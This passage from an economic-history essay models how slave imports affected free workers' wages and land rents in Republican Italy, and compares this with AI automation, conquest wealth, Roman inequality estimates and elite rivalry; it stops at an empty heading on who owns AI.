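*Y* is total output, *T* the amount of land and *N* the number of workers. *A* stands for whatever makes the same land and workers more productive, such as better presses or safer roads. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to extra workers. Suppose that the land is fixed, that *N* is the sum of free and slave workers, and that both do the same work equally well. In a competitive market, a worker then earns what one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product:

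*w = a·A·(T/N)^(1−a)*

Employers would lose money if they paid workers more than the last one hired adds to output, and would lose them to a rival if they paid less. As the number of workers, *N*, rises, each extra worker has less land to work on and adds less than the one before, so the wage falls. Landowners receive the rest of the output as rent.

This illustration assumes that *a* is 0.6, the free population stays at 4 million and everyone works. Scheidel estimates that the number of slaves grew from 200,000 to 1.2 million over about two centuries. That growth would raise *N* from 4.2 to 5.2 million, lower the wage by about 8 per cent and raise total rents by about 14 per cent.

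If output at the start is 100, free workers' pay drops from 57.1 to 52.5 and rents rise from 40 to 45.5. The slaves' product rises from 2.9 to 15.7, and their owners keep what is left after feeding and clothing them.

A smallholder earned income from both his labour and his land. If the 4 million free people had owned the land in equal shares, each would have ended up just under 1 per cent better off. A family needed about 86 per cent of the average holding to break even, and since that average includes the senators' estates, most families probably had less. A landless man lost the full 8 per cent. The model therefore implies that the same influx of slaves that barely affected a comfortable smallholder would have hurt his sons if they divided the farm and each inherited a third.

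The result depends on which of the rival readings of the census is used for the population figures. The middle count here starts with 200,000 slaves.

| Case | Workers, millions | Wage | Total rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 4.2 to 5.2 | −8% | +14% |
| Low count with Scheidel's slaves | 4.7 to 5.2 | −4% | +6% |
| Low count with Brunt's slaves | 5.0 to 7.0 | −13% | +22% |
| Middle count | 5.15 to 8.2 | −17% | +32% |
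| Ten times as many workers | 10-fold | −60% | 4-fold |

On the middle count, the growth of the free population would have cut the wage by about 11 per cent even with no extra slaves. Counting everyone as a worker also understates the slaves' effect on the wage, because a smaller share of purchased slaves than of free people were small children or old people. If 40 per cent of free people and two-thirds of slaves worked, the wage falls by 12 per cent in the first case.

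All these losses are small for a change that took two hundred years, and other things could easily have reversed them. In the illustration, a 9 per cent rise in *A*, or about 0.04 per cent a year, cancels the fall in the wage. So does a 24 per cent increase in land. Oxen, wine presses and drained fields would also have pushed wages up by giving each worker more to work with. When provincial tribute paid for the growth of Rome, buyers bid up the price of wine, which made a vineyard hand worth more in money, though he lost some of the gain if he had to buy his own food at the higher prices. *Population, Technology, and Economic Growth in the Roman World*, a study that uses both economic theory and archaeological signs of rising consumption, accepts that fixed land held incomes down but gives more weight to the economy's ability to respond to a growing population.

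A tenfold increase in workers is harder to offset. *A* would have to reach two and a half times its old level to keep the wage unchanged. That requires growth of less than half a per cent a year over two centuries, but nearly 5 per cent a year over twenty years.

### Scheidel's puzzle

The model takes the supply of slaves as given, but somebody paid for most of them. Scheidel argues that Romans would not have spent cash on several million slaves unless labour was scarce for a long time. He thinks a cultural taste for owning people cannot explain purchases so large and regular. If labour was scarce, free workers should have been able to ask for good pay, and the large sums that commanders paid their soldiers in the civil wars seem to confirm that they could.

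The quarrels over land suggest that labour was instead plentiful and cheap, because when many people are desperate for farms, there are usually too many people for the land. Scheidel finds it hard to see how a strong demand for labour could coincide with a violent struggle over land, and writes: "At present, I see no way of resolving this paradox."

He knows of places where the first half of it happened. In sixteenth-century Portugal, many people left for the colonies while money flowed in, and towns grew, wages rose and slavery increased. The Netherlands had similar conditions a little later, but drew in free foreigners instead of slaves. Italy in the last two centuries BC also had wealth coming in and men going out, along with Tiberius Gracchus and a crowd that wanted farms.

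Scheidel also casts some doubt on the land hunger. Augustus stopped founding colonies after 14 BC and no unrest followed, even though Italy by almost any estimate had more people than in the Gracchi's time. If crowding had caused the earlier violence, there should have been more of it under Augustus.

Under this model, the paradox may be less complete than Scheidel thinks. He reasons as if the ratio of people to land decided everything, so that either land or labour could be scarce but not both. If *A* had risen by 30 per cent while the slaves were arriving, because of Rome's growing demand for wine and oil, the wage would have risen by about 19 per cent and rents by about 48 per cent. Employers would have been short of workers, and a younger son would have found farms harder to afford even as his wages rose. The 30 per cent rise is hypothetical, and nobody has measured one, but the arithmetic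 shows that landowners could have bought slaves eagerly in the same decades as poor citizens clamoured for land.

### Whether slaves and free men did the same work

Scheidel thinks separate markets for slaves and free workers explain only part of the puzzle. If owners mainly wanted cooks, clerks and vine-dressers, they could have paid high prices for skilled slaves while unskilled citizens had no work. But Romans also bought slaves for ordinary farm work and menial jobs.

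The economist Peter Temin argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (2001) that slaves and free people formed a single labour force. In his definition, a labour market exists when enough workers can change jobs or towns to keep pay for similar work roughly equal. He says free workers met that test because no guild or hereditary rule tied them to a trade, and slaves came close because owners often freed them and Roman society accepted them afterwards. A slave who hoped for freedom had a reason to learn a skill and work hard, as did a free man who hoped for better pay.

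The strength of Temin's argument depends on the kind of work slaves did. An owner who beats a slave manager for a bad year may be punishing bad luck, and can expect more of it, so promising a reward works better. But an overseer can see at once whether a field hand is digging. Temin accepts that in the fields punishment was easy to use and individual rewards were hard to design. His case for a unified market is therefore weakest for farm slaves, on whom the displacement thesis depends.

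Groen-Vallinga (2017), in *The Roman world of work*, takes a position between these two. She puts slaves and free people in the same labour market but treats legal status, like sex, as a barrier within it. She also thinks the empire had many local markets with limited movement between them. Temin cites similar pay at mines in Egypt and in Dacia, roughly modern Romania, as a sign that wages moved together across the empire. Groen-Vallinga replies that the emperor's officials probably ran the mines in both places and set a standard rate.

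Temin and Groen-Vallinga both write about the Empire, but the Republic's markets were probably no better connected. In the model, a million slaves lower every free worker's pay by 8 per cent. If most of those slaves worked in Rome, Campania and coastal Etruria, and barriers of the kind Groen-Vallinga describes made it hard for free workers to move away, pay would have fallen much further in those places and hardly at all in the Apennines.

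Some Romans evidently thought about competition for work. The old land law that Appian describes obliged landholders to employ some free men. Suetonius, a biographer who wrote in the early second century AD, reports that Julius Caesar required owners of grazing land to make sure that at least a third of their herdsmen were free-born men (Life of Julius Caesar, chapter 42). He also reports that an engineer offered to move some heavy columns to the Capitol cheaply (Life of Vespasian, chapter 18). The emperor Vespasian rewarded the engineer for the invention but declined to use it, saying that he must be allowed to feed his poor.

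Neither story is straightforward evidence. Caesar may have wanted reliable men in the pastures more than jobs for the unemployed, because slave herdsmen roamed the hills armed and Spartacus had led tens of thousands of slaves in revolt a generation earlier. Another possible motive was keeping up the population of Rome and Italy, since Suetonius describes measures for that in the same chapter. Vespasian ruled a century after the Republic ended, and he turned down a machine rather than slave labour. Still, his joke, if he made it, only works for people who already believed that a cheaper way of doing a job could deprive the poor of a living.

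### Men away in the army

Like Appian and Badian, Scheidel connects the demand for slaves with conscription. He adds that military service "thinned out" the market for free labour, so employers had to keep finding and training replacements, which costs money even when many men are looking for work. In *Real Slave Prices and the Relative Cost of Slave Labor*, Scheidel (2005) generalises this to the ancient Mediterranean, arguing that slavery spread where citizens had heavy and unpredictable duties and slaves were easy to get, and did badly where free people stayed put.

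Landowners acquired far more slaves than they needed to replace the men serving in the army. A free population of 4 million would have included about 1.24 million adult men. If 13 per cent of them were serving, as Hopkins calculated for citizens, about 160,000 were missing from the workforce. A million extra slaves, two-thirds of them working, supplied about 670,000 workers, roughly four times as many.

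The risk of losing free workers to the army could still have mattered more to landowners than the number actually conscripted, since any man of military age might be called up. But Rome's armies had shrunk by the generation before 133 BC, so if this explanation were right, landowners should have been less eager for slaves in the same decades when Tiberius is supposed to have seen them everywhere.

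### What a slave cost, and who gained

The cost of a slave gives a better idea of what slavery could do to free pay. For an owner,

*yearly cost = price × (interest + mortality) + upkeep.*

Interest is what the purchase money could have earned elsewhere. Mortality is the chance that the slave dies during the year and the owner loses his investment, as he also would if the slave escaped. This total limits free workers' pay, because nobody would pay a free man more for the same year's work if slaves were on sale at that price.

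Rathbone puts the price of a slave at 2,000 sesterces and upkeep at 300 a year. Assuming interest of 6 per cent and mortality of 4 per cent, a slave cost 500 sesterces a year, or 2 sesterces a day over 250 working days. A legionary earned 450 a year before Caesar doubled the pay, so the ceiling that slave labour set on free workers' pay was close to a soldier's wage.

| Change | Yearly cost of a slave, sesterces |
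|---|---|
| Price 2,000, interest 6% | 500 |
| Price 2,000, interest 12% | 620 |
| Price falls to 1,000, interest 6% | 400 |
| Slave costs nothing to buy | 300 |

More than half the cost of a slave was upkeep, so a large influx of captives after a victory could halve the purchase price and still lower the ceiling on free workers' pay by only a fifth. Competition from slaves could not push free workers' pay below what it cost to keep one person alive and fit to work.

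The formula also weakens the first half of Scheidel's puzzle. Plunder gave rich Romans more money than they had good uses for, and investors with spare money accept a lower return. A fall in interest from 12 to 6 per cent makes a slave about a fifth cheaper to own, even if labour is no scarcer than before. A free labourer with a wife and children also had to earn enough to feed all of them, while the owner of a male slave without a family fed one man and bought a replacement when he died. An estate owner might therefore have preferred slaves even to free men who were close to hunger. If Roth is right that many estate slaves lived in families, this advantage was smaller. Buying slaves shows that free labour cost more than a slave's keep plus depreciation on the purchase price, but it doesn't show that free workers lived well.

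When few captives are for sale, buyers bid until a slave costs as much as the free worker he would replace, so the free wage sets the price of slaves rather than the other way round. Slavery lowers the limit on free workers' pay only when owners can keep buying more slaves at the going price. In Italy that probably happened in bursts, after large military campaigns.

Slave prices elsewhere varied enormously. Guthmann's *La economía de la esclavitud grecorromana* summarises a model he built with Scheidel to explain why. In Athens in the fourth century BC, an adult slave cost 180 to 250 drachmas, or 150 to 200 days' unskilled wages. In Roman Egypt in the first two centuries AD, the price was 900 to 1,400 drachmas, or about 1,000 days' wages. After allowing for death, flight and manumission, an owner could expect a yearly return of 12 to 16 per cent in Athens and around 10 per cent in Egypt.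 Adding 4 per cent for mortality to these rates puts the yearly cost of the purchase, before upkeep, at about 32 days' wages in Athens and about 140 in Egypt.

Guthmann and Scheidel attribute the difference to supervision. In Athens, slaves made up at least half of the workforce and many citizens were away at war, so owners ran out of free overseers. They had to appoint slaves as overseers and keep them loyal with bonuses, a share of the profits or a promise of freedom. Each additional slave therefore brought in less, so buyers offered less for him. In Egypt, fewer than one worker in ten was a slave, and overseers were easy to find.

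The explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to easily rule out other explanations, such as a richer supply of captives in the Aegean. Low Egyptian wages account for only some of the gap, since Scheidel finds that slaves in Egypt were also expensive when priced in grain. For Republican Italy, he says that slave prices are very poorly known and were probably low relative to wages. Hopkins thought slaves were seldom cheap. Both views can be right if Italian wages were fairly high, but that is the point in dispute.

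If supervision grew more expensive as slavery spread, the expense also limited slavery's growth. A landowner could watch a few slaves himself, but one with five hundred needed a hierarchy of overseers and had to share the proceeds with them. That would have slowed the fall in free workers' pay and created some fairly good jobs for free men who could manage a workforce.

### Were ordinary Romans getting poorer?

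If slaves and population growth had sharply lowered free workers' pay, people should have eaten worse and grown up shorter. Most of the evidence Scheidel reviewed in 2007 is against this. Wim Jongman's survey of excavated animal bones found that their number surged at many sites in Italy and the provinces, which suggests that people were eating more meat. Geoffrey Kron measured Roman-period skeletons and found that men were on average about as tall as mid-twentieth-century Europeans. Shipwrecks, mining and the supply of coins also peaked in the late Republic and early Empire.

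The wrecks and coins could reflect the spending of a rich minority. Heights are better evidence of ordinary living standards, because a population's average height depends on how well most people eat. But Kron's average covers a thousand years, from 500 BC to AD 500, so it cannot show whether young men in 133 BC were shorter than their grandfathers. Jongman and Gerda Klein Goldewijk divided the skeletons into half-centuries, and their preliminary results suggested improvement for at least part of the period. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten interpreted the bones differently. Scheidel concluded that the data were still too poorly dated, and perhaps too unrepresentative, to settle the matter.

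Written evidence from the Empire is gloomier. Scheidel (2008), in *Real wages in Roman Egypt*, compared pay with prices in the first three centuries AD and found that unskilled workers could afford little beyond what they needed to survive. Their incomes resembled those of poor workers in parts of Europe and Asia in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Groen-Vallinga reaches a similar view of Italian cities between AD 1 and 300, where there were more workers than work and the few recorded wages are low. Building and shipping were seasonal, so a labourer could be idle for months.

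Egypt had few slaves and very low pay, while Athens had many slaves and, by Guthmann's figures, unskilled wages of half a drachma to one and a half drachmas a day. This is the opposite of what we would expect if slavery explained low wages. The most likely reason, which Guthmann gives, is that traders moved slaves to where labour was most valuable, so slaves became concentrated in places where pay was already high. Their arrival may still have kept wages in those places lower than they would otherwise have been. Comparing regions cannot reveal that effect, and there is no series of wages for Italy that could.

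The best guess is that slavery modestly lowered what landless men in Italy could earn, compared with what they would have earned without it. Their standard of living may not have fallen below their grandfathers'. No evidence shows that competition from slaves reduced free workers across Italy to misery. They could still have been angry at being worse off than neighbouring landowners, even if they were no poorer than their fathers.

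### Slaves and AI as substitutes for free workers

Slaves are people and software is not known to be, so the comparison with AI holds only for the employer's accounts. The same formula applies there because an AI system that does a worker's job has a price, wears out or becomes obsolete, and needs electricity, though the amounts are very different.

| | Slaves in Roman Italy | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
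| Purchase | Large sum per worker | Large sum for chips; each further copy of the software costs almost nothing |
| Upkeep | Food and clothing, with a floor set by the human body | Energy and computing, with no such floor |
| Range of tasks | Nearly everything a free worker could do, from the first day | Whatever developers have worked out how to automate; physical work also needs machines |
| Growth in supply | About 0.9% a year over two centuries | World computing capacity grew about 29% a year from 1980 to 2007 |
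| Later life | Many became free and competed for work as citizens | No equivalent |

The figure for slaves is the rise from 200,000 to 1.2 million over two hundred years. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) cites a thousandfold increase in computing between the dates shown. Free Romans had generations to adjust to slavery. The upkeep row matters as much. Cheap slaves could push free workers' pay down only to the cost of keeping one person, which is just enough to live on. Computing that cost less than a person's food would cap pay below what anyone could live on.

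Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council, works out what happens to pay after artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He defines this as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with computers, given enough computing power. Each task then has a cost in computing. If replicating an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes a certain amount, the bookkeeper is worth exactly the computing she saves:

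*wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replicate the worker.*

The worker keeps a job, because computing remains scarce and someone can always use the computing capacity her work frees up. But her pay no longer grows with the economy. As computing capacity grows without limit, so does output, while total pay stays below a fixed ceiling, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

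Restrepo separates two kinds of work. "Bottleneck" tasks, such as producing energy or food, are those the economy must do more of to keep growing, and firms eventually automate all of them. "Supplementary" tasks, perhaps live performance or hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows. People may keep some of these tasks, but that does not make the work well paid, because an employer would replace a waiter whose wage rose above the computing cost of automating his job.

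By his numbers, the end point is some way off. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 at the low end, so eight billion brains had about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. At the pace of growth between 2007 and 2023, computers would take about 26 years to close the gap. They could close it much sooner in practice, because an AI system need not use as many operations as a brain to do the same job.

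Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce things. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wage there. In an efficient economy, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must already be producing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone. The proof fails if the group also needs land, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

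It fails in Roman Italy. The model above held land fixed, and free workers' pay fell by 8 per cent. Restrepo says that wages and land rents together would still rise, and in the Roman illustration they do, from 97.1 to 97.9. He finds this reassuring because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." In Italy some people owned a great deal of land and others none, so the free population as a whole could gain while every landless man in it lost. Restrepo expects AGI to keep such losses small by expanding the supply of land and energy. Romans could do little to expand the supply of land in Italy, and this may be the biggest difference between the two cases.

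The route to that end depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and workers to move between tasks as they do. If firms have plenty of computing but are waiting for better software, pay can drop suddenly when the software works, because workers had been earning a premium for a skill that nothing else could supply. AI could follow either route, but Rome was a pure case of the first, because slaves could do almost any job from the start and only their number held owners back.

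### When AI makes workers redundant

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, finds that what becomes scarce once AI is plentiful depends on whether AI can finish a job without a person. He builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which workers, human or artificial, try to solve problems and pass the ones they can't solve to somebody who knows more. In the model, the stock of problems worth solving is limited.

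While there are more problems than AI can handle, computing has a price, people earn money by reducing how much of it is needed, and no one is unemployed. Once there is more computing than the problems require and AI can work alone, spare computing becomes worthless, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. The result reverses if each job still needs a person for judgement, liability or a physical act. Human time is then the bottleneck, so all income goes to labour, and pay becomes more equal because deep knowledge adds less when people work with a capable AI that costs nothing to use.

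The owners of problems are in the position of Roman landlords. In Italy a "problem" was a field that needed working, and nobody could make many more of them. Garicano thinks a modern economy can create more problems. Suppose an AI system solves 80 per cent of the tasks it attempts, each solved task is worth 1, and turning a messy need into a task with clear instructions and a checkable result costs 0.5. A firm then gains an average of 0.3 per task before paying for computing, so firms keep creating tasks until computing is scarce again and earns 0.3. Human pay then stays above zero. If preparing a task costs 0.8 or more, firms stop creating them and less skilled workers lose their jobs.

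This is a useful correction to the idea that cheap machines must ruin workers, but a positive wage may still be too low to live on. And as AI systems get better at writing instructions and checking results, they make it cheaper to create tasks but also remove some of the last steps that needed a person.

Garicano uses radiology as an example of work in which AI still needs people. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and within a year software was beating them on some benchmarks. But by 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay had reached record highs. People are still needed because scans vary more in real hospitals than in tests, the law requires somebody to be responsible, and much of the job consists of managing patients. However, radiologists are unusually protected by licences and long training, which junior copywriters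 don't have.

The evidence for young workers was already worse in 2025. Garicano cites a Stanford University study of payroll data in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that early-career employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI. Yet when Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents who used an AI assistant, the least experienced and least skilled improved the most. Both results are possible in Garicano's model, since an assistant can make novices better at each call and also reduce the number of novices a firm needs.

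The payroll finding does not prove that AI caused the decline. Occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, also hired heavily during the pandemic and are sensitive to interest rates. Firms that want to cut costs usually begin by not recruiting. A stronger test compares junior and senior staff in the same occupation and the same firm, since a general slump should hit both. Even that test can miss firms that stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work later, and workers who keep their jobs but lose bargaining power over pay.

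## Conquest wealth and rivalry among the rich, in Rome and with AI

Much of the money that reached the Roman rich in the Republic's last two centuries came from outside Italy, and some of the largest estates inside Italy had belonged to other rich men. The rich could therefore get richer without evicting smallholders, and wealth could have become far more concentrated even if Launaro is right that free farmers held on in most districts. That wealth could also have damaged the Republic through fights among the rich.

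### Where the money came from

The first very large sums were indemnities that Rome imposed on defeated enemies. Carthage agreed in 201 BC to pay 10,000 talents over fifty years, and in 188 BC Antiochus III, who ruled Syria and much of the Near East, agreed to pay 15,000. A talent was a Greek unit worth about 24,000 sesterces, so the two indemnities came to some 600 million sesterces. Rome also took booty, and ancient figures for the treasure it seized from Macedon after its victory in 168 BC range from 120 million to 300 million sesterces.

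Pompey's conquests in the east brought in more. Plutarch's *Life of Pompey* reports the inscriptions displayed in Pompey's victory procession of 61 BC. They put the state's yearly revenue at 50 million drachmas (200 million sesterces) before his campaigns and 85 million after them, although the wording could also mean that the campaigns added 85 million. They also listed 20,000 talents in coin and plate that Pompey was giving to the treasury. Appian, in *The Mithridatic Wars*, counts 75.1 million drachmas of silver coin in the same procession.

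Rosenstein argues in *Bellum se ipsum alet* that most of Rome's wars in the early second century BC cost the state more than they brought in, at least in the short run, and that citizens and allies covered the difference with their own taxes. But a war could lose money for the treasury and still make its commander rich. Roselaar and Helm point out in *Spoils and the Roman Republic* that the surviving totals for spoils mostly record what generals deposited with the state, and leave out what soldiers, officers and private contractors kept. They also report James Tan's argument that senators kept the government small so that it would not interfere with their own chances of profit.

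Ordinary soldiers got a share, but senior men got far more. The smallest payment to any of Pompey's men was 1,500 drachmas, or 6,000 sesterces, which was more than thirteen years' pay at 450 sesterces a year. Plutarch's *Life of Lucullus* says that the general Lucullus had given his men 950 drachmas each. The elder Pliny's *Natural History* says that Pompey gave 100 million sesterces to his deputies and financial officers. If 25 men divided it equally, each received 4 million, nearly 700 times the smallest payment to a soldier. Soldiers noticed such gaps. In 167 BC the army that had conquered Macedon protested about its reward, which was generous by earlier standards but looked small beside the treasure on display.

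Conquered provinces kept bringing in money after the fighting stopped. Rome had few officials, so it auctioned the right to collect many provincial taxes to companies of *publicani*, or public contractors. Wang (2025), in *The Publicani and the Governors of Asia*, says most of them were equestrians, the rich citizens who ranked just below senators. A company promised the treasury a fixed sum and kept whatever it collected beyond that. A company that bid too high could ask its friends in politics for help. In 61 BC the contractors for Asia, the Roman province in what is now western Turkey, asked to have their payments reduced. Crassus, a senator famous for his wealth, supported them, and two years later Caesar, as consul, cancelled a third of what they owed.

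Provincials who could not pay had to borrow, often from Romans. Sulla demanded 20,000 talents from the cities of Asia in the 80s BC. Plutarch says that by about 70 BC they had paid twice that sum and, because of the interest, still owed 120,000. If they paid in equal yearly instalments over fourteen years, the interest rate was about 22 per cent a year. In his letters, Cicero describes a loan to the town of Salamis in Cyprus at 48 per cent, made through agents by Brutus, who later helped to kill Caesar. He also mentions a king of Cappadocia whose payments to Pompey of 33 talents a month did not cover the interest. If the rate was 12 per cent a year, the king owed Pompey at least 79 million sesterces.

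### A few fortunes, and how little they reveal

Plutarch, in *Life of Crassus*, writes that Crassus started with 300 talents and was worth 7,100 before he left to fight the Parthians in 55 BC. Plutarch says he made most of it from "fire and war". When Sulla killed his enemies and sold their property, Crassus bought it. He also bought burning houses, and those next door, from frightened owners at very low prices, and had more than 500 slaves who were architects and builders. He didn't need to drive peasants off the land to do any of this, although he also owned valuable estates with the labourers on them.

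Theodor Mommsen's *The History of Rome* puts Crassus's fortune at 170 million sesterces, converting Plutarch's figure into Roman money. The elder Pliny says that Crassus's land alone was worth 200 million. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and neither Plutarch nor Pliny had seen the accounts. No ancient writer gives a total for Pompey's fortune, but Appian's *Civil Wars* mentions a proposal in 44 BC to pay his son 50 million drachmas for the property Caesar's side had confiscated.

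| | Sesterces | Years of a soldier's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share for one of Pompey's soldiers | 6,000 | 13 |
| Estate of Demetrius, Pompey's former slave | 96 million | 213,000 |
| Crassus, everything he owned (Plutarch) | 170 million | 379,000 |
| Crassus, land only (Pliny) | 200 million | 444,000 |
| Compensation proposed for Pompey's property | 200 million | 444,000 |

Crassus used to say that nobody was rich unless he could maintain a legion on his yearly income. At the usual return of about 6 per cent, his 170 million sesterces brought in about 10 million a year. Basic pay for a legion of 5,000 men was 2.25 million a year, so he could have paid four legions and had money left over, though he would still have needed to provide their officers and equipment.

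Plutarch gives the figure for Demetrius, who was not the only freed slave to become extremely rich. Pliny describes another, Isidorus, who in 8 BC left 4,116 slaves, 257,000 animals besides his oxen, and 60 million sesterces in cash. Writers recorded these men because they were extraordinary, so their fortunes don't show how rich the average senator was, let alone everyone else. *Roman Wealth and Wealth Inequality in Comparative Perspective* notes that only a few highly local sets of data on Roman wealth or income survive, so any figure for the whole population has to come from a model.

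### Estimates of Roman income inequality

The best-known model, from Scheidel and Friesen's *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* (2009), describes the empire around AD 150, almost two centuries after the Republic ended. The paper begins by estimating total income in three ways: from what people consumed, from what they earned, and from how wages and subsistence compared with average income in better-documented pre-industrial societies. The results converged on a little under 20 billion sesterces a year for 70 million people.

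They then estimated the incomes of the rich. Senators had to own at least a million sesterces, equestrians 400,000 and many town councillors 100,000. There were about 600 senators, perhaps 20,000 or more equestrians and 130,000 councillors, as well as other rich people without rank. To estimate how wealth was distributed among these households, Scheidel and Friesen assumed that the number of households fell by a fixed proportion each time wealth doubled, and they tried several proportions. If the number halved at each doubling, the richest household would have owned an implausible 16.4 billion sesterces. A fall of three-quarters gave a top fortune of only 64 million, well below Crassus's. A fall of two-thirds gave about 250 million, which fits the ancient reports.

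Everybody else had to live on what the rich and the state did not take, so most people must have lived near subsistence. In the resulting estimate, 1.5 per cent of households received 15 to 25 per cent of all income, an average of 10 to 17 times the mean household income. A middle group of up to about 10 per cent of households received a similar share. The estimated Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one household has everything, was 0.42 to 0.44.

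That sounds moderate, but a poor society cannot reach a Gini near 1, because most of its people would starve. The highest level it can reach is roughly

*1 − subsistence income ÷ average income.*

Scheidel and Friesen calculated that the empire may have had about 80 per cent of the inequality that was possible.

Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025), in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, rebuilt the estimate region by region for AD 165. They put the Gini at 0.46, slightly higher than the earlier estimate, and the share of the top 1 per cent at 19 per cent. They also assumed that people could survive on less, 250 kilograms of wheat a year against an average income of 750. This raises the highest possible Gini to 0.67, so Rome had 69 per cent of the possible inequality, a lower percentage than in the earlier estimate. By the same measure, Han China in AD 2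 was at 80 per cent and the Aztec empire in 1492 at 89.

Alfani and his co-authors argue that greater inequality made empires less stable. China fell into rebellion and civil war soon after AD 2, and some of the Aztecs' most heavily exploited provinces joined the Spanish, whereas Rome had enjoyed a long peace by AD 165. Three empires, each examined at one chosen date, are weak evidence for a general rule, and floods, famines and a Spanish invasion also contributed to the instability.

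The Republic might have been more or less unequal than any of these. Milanovic (2019), in *Income Level and Income Inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean Region, c. 14–700*, starts closer to the Republic, in AD 14, and finds low inequality between individuals. Scheidel (2022), in *Roman economic performance and inequality*, defends such models, arguing that the size of the economy and comparisons with other societies leave little room for very different answers. This argument is stronger for a whole empire than for the city of Rome in 60 BC, where a few men had just divided the plunder of the east.

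### The price of office

Conquest wealth led to political trouble most clearly through elections. Roman magistrates received no salary, and candidates spent heavily on games, dinners and gifts. By the first century BC many also bribed voters. Rome passed increasingly harsh laws against bribery in 67, 63, 55 and 52 BC, which suggests that none of them worked. Cicero wrote to his brother that candidates in the consular elections of 54 BC might offer as much as 10 million sesterces to the century, or voting group, that voted first, because others tended to follow its choice. So many candidates were borrowing that the interest rate in Rome doubled from 4 to 8 per cent a year.

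A candidate who won could expect to govern a province afterwards and recover his costs there. If he had borrowed 10 million sesterces at 8 per cent, he would owe 12.6 million three years later. Cicero, who was proud of his honesty as a governor, made a lawful gain of 2.2 million in Cilicia, in southern Turkey, so a man with that debt could not repay it by governing as Cicero did. In 70 BC Cicero had prosecuted Verres, a governor of Sicily, for stealing 40 million. He told the court that Verres had planned in advance to keep the first year's profits for himself, give the second year's to his friends and lawyers, and use the third year's to bribe the jury. Cicero was trying to win a case, but his joke would have made sense only to people who already knew how governors thought.

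In 61 BC Caesar's creditors tried to stop him leaving for his province in Spain, and Crassus guaranteed 830 talents of his debts, about 20 million sesterces. Caesar fought a profitable war there and returned able to stand for consul. Catiline, a nobleman deep in debt who had repeatedly lost elections, had no province from which to repay what he owed. In 63 BC he plotted an armed rising and promised to cancel debts. Candidates this deep in debt could face bankruptcy and exile if they lost an election, so they had reason to take risks that a secure senator would not.

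Romans understood that candidates borrowed to win office and expected to repay the loans by governing a province. In 52 BC Pompey carried a law that made magistrates wait five years between holding office in Rome and governing a province. Lenders would then have to wait longer for repayment, and would presumably be less willing to finance a campaign.

New money made Roman elections more expensive without greatly changing who won them. Erich Gruen found in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974) that the great majority of consuls in the thirty years before the civil war of 49 BC came from families that had held the office before. Alexander Yakobson argues in *Elections and Electioneering in Rome* (1999) that bribery is also evidence that ordinary voters still had some power, because candidates would not have paid for votes that did not matter.

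### Too many contenders for the same posts

Peter Turchin, who helped to devise the coin-hoard test, and the historian Sergey Nefedov offer a more general explanation in *Secular Cycles* (2009). Their structural-demographic theory tracks population size, elite numbers and incomes, the strength of the state, and political violence over centuries. When the population grows, land becomes expensive and labour cheap. Landowners prosper, more families can afford to live as members of the elite, and eventually they far outnumber the high positions. Disappointed contenders then turn against the winners and recruit followers among the poor. Violence continues until war, execution or impoverishment has reduced the elite's numbers.

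Turchin later wrote the pressure towards instability as a product, adapting earlier work by Jack Goldstone:

*Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD*

- *MMP*, mass mobilisation potential, rises when wages fall behind average output, when more people live in towns, and when more of them are in their twenties.
- *EMP*, elite mobilisation potential, rises when there are more elite contenders for each post and when their average income falls relative to output per head.
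- *SFD*, state fiscal distress, rises with public debt and with distrust of the government.

For Rome, Turchin and Nefedov describe a long expansion from 350 to 180 BC, growing strain until about 130 BC, and a century of crisis that ended in 30 BC. Parts of this account fit well. Rome continued to elect two consuls a year while the number of men below them rose. Before Sulla's reforms there were six praetors, the magistrates next in rank, so at best one in three could become consul. Sulla raised the number of praetors to eight and of quaestors, the junior financial magistrates, to twenty, so at best one praetor in four and one quaestor in ten could become consul, before allowing for deaths and for men who held the consulship twice. The lists of condemned citizens under Sulla, and again after Caesar's murder, also thinned the elite, as the theory describes.

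There is no way to count the rich men in the Republic who wanted office and failed to get it. Scheidel and Friesen say that nobody knows how many equestrians there were even under the emperors, and that the usual figure of 40,000 is only a guess. Devereaux objects more broadly that the data this kind of history needs for its equations do not exist for most pre-modern societies.

Fiscal distress, one of the three terms, also probably fell when the model implies it should have risen. If Pompey's inscriptions are even roughly accurate, state revenue rose by 70 per cent in the 60s BC, so fiscal distress should have fallen shortly before the final civil wars. Because the terms are multiplied together, a low value for one lowers the whole product. A defender of the model could reply that distrust mattered more than debt, but nobody can measure distrust for Rome either.

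Rivalry was not new either. Ambitious men had been competing for the two consulships since long before 133 BC, and Roselaar and Helm cite Karl-Joachim Hölkeskamp, who thinks that competition for glory in war helped create the Roman nobility and its shared rules. The theory gives a plausible reason why this rivalry became more dangerous, but the record of debts and bribes explains more with fewer guesses, because it shows particular men who would have been ruined by losing.

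### Who owns AI

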